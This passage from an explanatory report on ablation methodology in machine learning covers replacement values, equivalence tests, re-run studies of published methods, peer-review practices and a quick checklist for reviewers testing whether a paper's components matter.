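Deleting a part often also makes the model smaller, reduces its computation, and removes side benefits such as averaging. A stand-in of equal size and compute keeps these constant, as the random words in Roth and colleagues' experiment did almost perfectly. ARC Prize's transformer matched HRM only in size. Glass and colleagues matched size and compute, since TRM and STRM have the same number of parameters and both call their network 21 times per round of refinement on Sudoku. Deletion is still worth testing, as Tan and colleagues did, because if performance doesn't drop, no stand-in is needed.

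The replacement value can also do harm itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) studies this for parts of a trained language model. Setting a part's output to zero deletes the information it carried about the input, but it may also give later layers a value they have never received or one that normally represents something else. Li and Janson call the effect of such misleading values spoofing. To reduce it, they search for the constant that harms task performance least. This constant also carries no information about the input, so if another uninformative replacement does more harm, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

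They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median part, replacing its output with the best constant caused only 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. About eight ninths of that part's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from the replacement value, so a poorly chosen replacement can make a part that does almost nothing look essential.

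### Retuning and retraining

Removing a part often changes a method's best settings. Van Laarhoven showed, in work on L2 penalties, that removing a part may only change the effective learning rate. ARC Prize did not tune its transformer, but this did not undermine the conclusion because the transformer scored nearly as well as the hierarchical model. If it had scored 20 points below that model, nobody could have told whether the missing hierarchy or the lack of tuning was responsible.

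Both models in a comparison need careful tuning. Glass and colleagues tuned the weight decay of each model separately and searched widely for good TRM settings. They also trained TRM at STRM's higher learning rate, which did not help. Their modified training recipe brought TRM to 88.3% on Sudoku-Extreme, slightly above its published score, so STRM's lead does not come from a poorly tuned baseline. However, STRM is a new design, not just a retuned TRM without the second state. It shows that a good model can do without that state, but it does not measure what the state contributes inside TRM.

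Removing a part from a trained model doesn't always show whether the design needs it; sometimes the model must be retrained without that part. Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the puzzle identifier that TRM receives with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. TRM is trained on a puzzle's examples but doesn't receive them at test time. Only the identifier connects them to the test input, so without it the model can't determine which rule to apply. To find out whether the design needs identifiers, researchers would have to train a version that takes the examples as input. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had compared the two approaches, and that using the examples as input worked well on larger datasets of this kind, but identifiers worked significantly better on the small ARC collection.

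### Parts that cover for each other

Removing one part at a time can understate the importance of parts that do the same job. Suppose a method scores 80% with parts A and B, 79% if researchers remove either one, and 60% if they remove both. Each part seems to add only 1 point when tested alone, but together they add 20. Testing all four combinations reveals this overlap. In the GRPO experiments, for example, the importance weights may have looked dispensable partly because clipping kept them close to 1.

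Erasing a part at only one step can understate how much the model relies on it. In Rodrigues and Kang's experiments, erasing HRM's fast state at a single step did little harm on Sudoku, presumably because the model rebuilds it at the next step. Erasing it at every step did about as much harm as erasing the slow state at every step.

ARC Prize's data allow a similar check on the hierarchy. The hierarchy and the outer loop both make the network compute repeatedly, so the loop might have masked the hierarchy's contribution. If so, the hierarchy should have helped most with only one outer loop, but HRM and the transformer tied in that setting.

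### Seeds and the smallest difference that matters

Differences between random seeds also limit what an ablation can detect. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports "no significant difference" between two ways of training TRM to decide when to stop, which scored 86.1% and 87.4%. With 423,000 test puzzles, each score has a sampling error of about 0.05 points, so the sampling of puzzles can't explain the gap. The random seed could explain it if TRM's score varies enough between runs, but the paper gives only one score for each version.

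Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, do report this variation. They started from a model similar to HRM and added components one after another, with three seeds for each version. On one task, the Game of Life, the model predicts how a pattern of cells develops. The basic version was 61.95% accurate, with a standard deviation of 3.32 points between seeds. Adding a gate, which controls how much of each update the model accepts, raised accuracy to 64.24%, with a standard deviation of 2.59 points.

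The difference is 2.29 points, and its standard error is

√((3.32² + 2.59²) / 3) = 2.43

A standard t-test gives p ≈ 0.40, so the difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the gate does nothing. The 90% confidence interval is 2.29 ± 2.17 · 2.43, or about −3.0 to 7.6. The factor of 2.17 is so large because there are only three runs of each version. The data are compatible with the gate having no effect, subtracting 3 points or adding 7.

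An equivalence test assumes that the two versions differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Afterwards, they compute the 90% confidence interval for the difference and call the versions equivalent only if the whole interval lies between a loss and a gain of that size. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gain as large as the margin and one to rule out an equally large loss.

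Suppose Shakhvalieva and colleagues had chosen a margin of 1 point. The table shows the test applied to the gate and to the last component they added, a small amount of random noise in the model's states and inputs.

| Component and task | Change in accuracy | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, Game of Life | +2.29 | −3.0 to 7.6 | Undecided |
| Noise, Sudoku | +0.05 | −0.4 to 0.5 | Equivalent |
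| Noise, Game of Life | +4.26 | 3.7 to 4.8 | Matters |

Neither the gate on the Game of Life nor the noise on Sudoku has a statistically significant effect, but only the noise on Sudoku passes the equivalence test, which shows that removing it changes the score by no more than 1 point. The same noise adds about 4 points on the Game of Life, so someone who ran the ablation only on Sudoku would have discarded a useful component.

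Researchers have to set the margin before they see the interval because otherwise they can always choose one that fits. With a margin of 8 points, even the gate would pass. The margin also determines how many runs the test needs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, two equally accurate versions need about 150 runs each for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 1 point. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, three runs each are enough. Making training more stable can therefore be the most efficient way to improve an ablation.

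### An ablation of a reasoning method

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to test the parts of an interpretability method. They wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. They hypothesized that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills the base model already has, such as checking a result.

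To test this, they built a hybrid of the two models:

1. A small SAE sorts the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, training finds a steering vector that makes the base model reason in that way. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
3. The base model then writes the answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the SAE picks a category and the hybrid applies its vector.

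The hybrid's score is the share of the gap between the two models that it closes. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 39.1%, the hybrid 55.2% and the reasoning model 58.6%. The hybrid therefore closed (55.2 − 39.1) / (58.6 − 39.1) ≈ 83% of the gap. The average was about 76% over four pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning. For models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, the average was 11%, which fits the idea that imitation teaches new skills.

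A hybrid with this many parts could succeed for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so Venhoff and colleagues replaced the parts in turn for one small and one large pair of models. The table shows the share of the gap that each version closed, averaged over two sets of maths problems.

| Version | 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% for both |
| Random category | 20–28% |
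| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random category | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions in the text | −8% and 28% |

The random category is the most informative of these stand-ins because it changes only which vector the hybrid applies, while keeping the learned vectors, their strengths and the positions. Most of the effect disappears, so the choice of category matters. But about a quarter to a third of the effect remains, so some of the benefit comes from pushing the base model toward reasoning of any kind.

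The random vectors are less informative, because they make the hybrid worse than the base model with no steering. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and the drop from 77% to −28% exaggerates what the learned directions contribute. The version with both random vectors and random categories shows that the strength network can't produce the gain alone.

The ablations cover only two of the nine pairs of models. Venhoff and colleagues also trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that did best on separate validation problems, but the differences between versions are probably too large for this selection to explain. A stricter control would be to train a single steering vector for all positions, with no categories. If that vector also closed close to 77% of the gap, the hybrid would not need the SAE's categories, even though choosing the wrong category makes results worse.

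## What re-run studies and peer review catch

Most ablations are run by the researchers who proposed the method, in their own setup. A re-run study trains many published methods in one shared setup and compares each with the same baseline. The best-known re-run studies come from areas of machine learning other than interpretability, but they give some idea of how often a published improvement disappears when other researchers test it.

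### Loss functions for image search

In metric learning, a network learns to give similar images similar vectors, so that a program can search a collection for other pictures of the same bird species or product. Researchers have proposed many training losses for this purpose. By 2019, many papers had reported more than twice the accuracy of the 2006 contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart.

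In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 13 losses under equal conditions, one of them both with and without a rule for picking informative training pairs. They gave every loss the same pretrained network and image processing, tried 50 settings per loss on validation data, and repeated the training ten times with each loss's best settings. The table shows how often the most similar image in the collection belonged to the right class.

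| Images | Pretrained network only | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best newer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.4 points or narrower, so the best newer losses have a real advantage on cars and products. But that advantage is less than four points, and on birds a loss from 2006 scored highest.

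Weak baselines account for much of the published progress. Some of the low figures for the contrastive loss seem to go back to a 2016 paper that used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, which for 32 images means 16 of 496 possible pairs. Most later authors copied the low figures instead of training the baseline themselves. Others compared methods that used different networks. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird photos, ResNet50 already scores 48.7% and GoogleNet 41.1%. Most authors also had no validation set and picked their best result on the test set.

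### Changes to the transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why so few proposed changes to the transformer had been widely adopted. They trained about 50 variants of a 223-million-parameter model on the same data and, with few exceptions, with the same settings. They compared the variants on pretraining loss, language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

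Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the exceptions were small changes (such as a different activation function), changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that originated in the codebase Narang and colleagues used. The last group suggests that some gains depend on implementation details.

Fixed settings may favour the standard design, because people chose them for that design. To test this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the variant's first result, and the best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182. They also asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

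Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The main score was the average accuracy over 12 language tests, which had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three training runs of the baseline. Seven modifications scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored above that range and six scored below it.

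With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Two improvements remained significant. With one of them, HybridNorm, training later broke down on all three random seeds in a model with 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, sets all below-average attention weights to zero.

Even the evidence for Softpick is not very strong. The correction treats the baseline's standard deviation as exactly known, although it comes from only three runs. A t-test that accounts for this uncertainty, and also uses three runs of Softpick, gives p = 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 when multiplied by 19 to correct for the number of tests.

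The results at 3 billion parameters are also more favourable than the paper's title suggests. Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline in the smaller model completed training in the larger one, and all seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had been within the noise at the smaller size, so anyone who tested only that model would have called them dispensable, but they ranked first and third in the larger one. Zhao and colleagues trained only one baseline at the larger size, so an unlucky baseline run could have inflated all seven gains, but the noise would have to be several times larger than at the smaller size to account for them.

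The measured effect also depended on the choice of metric. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, the validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but accuracy on the language tests fell by 16 points.

### Why there is no rate for the whole field

Before any of these studies, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that authors too often propose many tweaks "absent proper ablation studies", when sometimes only one of them produces the gain. They link this to peer review, which favors technical novelty even though many gains come from tuning or data preparation. The history of metric learning fits this complaint well.

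None of the re-run studies drew a random sample, so they don't show that most published components do nothing. Musgrave and colleagues gave priority to recent conference papers on a single topic. Zhao and colleagues describe their set as curated, and included only methods that someone had already tested with at least 500 million parameters. Researchers are probably also more likely to re-run a literature they distrust, which would raise the share of failures.

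A re-run can also fail because it differs from the original method. For example, Zhao and colleagues tested HyperConnections, a way of linking layers, without part of the original design because their codebase couldn't support it. Their version scored two points below the baseline, but this is little evidence against the published method.

The rate also depends on how success is defined. In Narang and colleagues' results, 15 of 51 variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard transformer, but several of those used more parameters or computation. Zhao and colleagues put the number of meaningful improvements in the same study at about five.

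### What NeurIPS asks for

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, tells its reviewers to ask whether a paper's claims are "well supported". The word "ablation" does not appear in the reviewing guidelines, which mention baselines only for papers on real-world applications. Those papers should compare new methods with common approaches from inside and outside machine learning. NeurIPS doesn't tell reviewers to ask which component produced a gain, though a reviewer can still treat a missing ablation as weak support.

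In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. It encourages them to upload code, which "ideally should be self-contained and executable", and asks for an explanation if it isn't. Elsewhere, NeurIPS calls it "best practice" to include the code behind a main experimental result. These rules don't guarantee that a reviewer can run the method.

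NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but the result must be surprising, change how researchers approach an important question, and rest on more than one failed experiment. A proof that a widely used loss term has an average gradient of zero would probably qualify, but showing that one module in a little-known paper does nothing probably wouldn't.

The journal TMLR invites reproducibility studies and awards certificates for them. The NeurIPS 2026 journal track features 64 TMLR papers, so a replication published in TMLR could in principle also reach a conference audience.

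### How often reviewers request ablations

The best data come from *AblationBench*, which collected about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 submissions to ICLR, another large conference, from 2023 to 2025. For 48% of the submissions, at least one review mentioned ablations in some form, even if only to praise them. A language model then searched for concrete requests for an ablation that the paper lacked, and found them for 5,960 submissions, or 26%. This count leaves out requests that don't use the word "ablation".

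Authors usually add an ablation when reviewers ask for one. In a sample of 50 papers with such a request, 41 added the experiment, either in the authors' reply or in a later version. The requests do not seem to affect a paper's chances much, because 31% of the 5,960 submissions that received one were accepted, the same as the overall rate. These figures don't cover how often the new ablation showed that a component did nothing, or whether the authors then removed the component or changed their explanation of it.

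### A conference track for refutations

Reviewers have only a few weeks per paper, which is rarely enough to find and demonstrate a deep flaw. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that conferences open a separate track for refutations and critiques of published work. Unlike journals, conferences generally cannot attach a correction to a paper or force its withdrawal. Critics often resort to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their arguments.

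One of their examples is a paper that won an award at the ICML conference in 2022. It proposed protecting the privacy of training data by condensing the data into a small artificial set. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result it was meant to prove. In another case, a researcher found that the baseline for a new optimizer was badly tuned. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing the field would not value one.

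In the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and important, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the objections that main tracks already publish important refutations, one of which won an award, and that a special track might attract petty or hostile submissions. Another objection is that refutations can also be wrong. One team had to revise its critique after finding errors in its own experiments. The proposal would guard against this with strict review and the involvement of the original authors.

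Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and they wrote some of the refutations they cite. But their point about time applies strongly to components that do nothing, because a reviewer can ask for a model retrained without the component but can rarely train one before the deadline.

### Can language models plan the missing ablations?

AblationBench also uses the ICLR data above to test whether a language model can suggest the ablations that human reviewers requested. In another AblationBench task, a model reads a paper only up to the end of the method section and must predict which ablations the authors ran.

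The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average over the two tasks, and about a third of its suggestions matched one. In a check of 105 suggestions for the second task, 58 matched the authors' ablations, and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. Ten doctoral students did better on the same kind of task, with an F1 score of 0.66 compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

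Models were better at suggesting which components to remove than what to replace them with. When they did propose a change, it was often a different hyperparameter value rather than a meaningful replacement. This is a serious weakness because a well-chosen replacement often gives more information than a deletion, as it did when random words replaced CLIP's descriptions.

*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models design an ablation once someone has named the component. Experts rated designs for 100 ablations from language processing papers on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, while human experts averaged 4.80 on a smaller set. Models lost the most points for contradicting the paper's own setup. When a language model rated the designs instead, it hardly distinguished good ones from mediocre ones, so one model's approval of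 another's ablation plan is unreliable.

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 could show whether such help changes actual reviews. The organizers planned to randomly assign participating reviewers, separately for each paper, to work alone, with a language model, or with a language model and more structured guidance. A simple addition would be to count the ablations that reviewers request under each condition.

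### Checking that the code matches the paper

Sometimes a component does nothing because the paper describes it but the code leaves it out. *SciCoQA* (2026) introduces a test for finding mismatches between papers and their code, and distinguishes three kinds. The code may do something different from what the paper describes, such as L2 instead of L1 normalization. It may also omit a step the paper describes, or include an important component the paper never mentions.

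An undisclosed component can make a disclosed one look useful. Musgrave and colleagues found that the official code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's normalization parameters during training. According to the authors' explanation in the code, this added two points of accuracy on the bird photos, but the paper doesn't mention the freezing. Someone who read only the paper would have credited those points to the new method.

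*Dude* (2026) describes a system of language model agents that looks for mismatches by checking the paper against the code and the code against the paper. One agent discards code that has little to do with the paper's contribution. For example, code that stores weights as 8-bit numbers matters in a paper on model compression but not in one on a new form of attention. This filter prevents many trivial reports, but it could also discard an ordinary-looking step, such as the frozen parameters, that produces part of the gain.

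This kind of check requires the code. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which compares bioinformatics papers with their software, found that the code links in five papers no longer worked. The other 44 projects had usable code, but some of it was relatively inconsistent with the paper.

Even a perfect match between paper and code is no evidence that a component does anything, because a transform that cancels out in the paper also cancels out in the code. SciCoQA also excludes ordinary bugs by definition, so a reviewer still needs to test the running program.

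### Two hours with a paper

A reviewer with two hours can't retrain a model but can look for most kinds of idle component. The checks below are listed with the quickest first, and the times given are rough estimates.

1. **List the components (10 minutes).** Note which gain the authors credit to each component and which experiment supports it. Components that appear only together in every experiment need a question.
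2. **Examine the baselines (15 minutes).** Check whether the authors trained the baseline themselves, tuned it as carefully as their own method and used the same network. Compare the gain with the spread between seeds. An interpretability method also needs a control with random weights, and a method that describes activations in words needs a text-only control.
3. **Do the algebra (20 minutes).** Write the method as one formula and look for a cancellation. For a loss term, work out the gradient. For a component with a condition, check that the stated settings allow the condition to hold.
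4. **Read the code (25 minutes).** Find each component and follow its output to the loss or the final result. Compare the configuration files for the method and the baseline.
5. **Run one batch (30 minutes).** If the code works, replace the component's output with random numbers and see whether the result changes. Then do the same to a part that certainly matters, to confirm that the test can detect a change.
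6. **Request one experiment (20 minutes).** Choose the ablation most likely to change the assessment of the paper, and specify the stand-in, the number of seeds and the smallest difference that would matter.

The first two checks need only the paper and can catch the weak baselines and unequal networks that Musgrave and colleagues found. They also show which components the main claim depends on, so the reviewer can skip the others later. Algebra comes before code because a cancellation holds for every input, which may make a test run unnecessary. If nothing cancels, the formula shows which quantities to look for in the program. Running the code comes late because installation problems can easily use up the whole half hour.

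The reviewer should keep the last 20 minutes for requesting ablations, even if an earlier check is unfinished. Authors have the trained models and the computing power, and the ICLR sample suggests that they usually run an ablation when a reviewer describes it concretely. The reviewer should also request an ablation for most cancellations. The scale factor in the gated SAE is redundant, but removing it made training slightly worse. A reviewer who finds a similar component should therefore ask for a version retrained without it before concluding that it is unnecessary.
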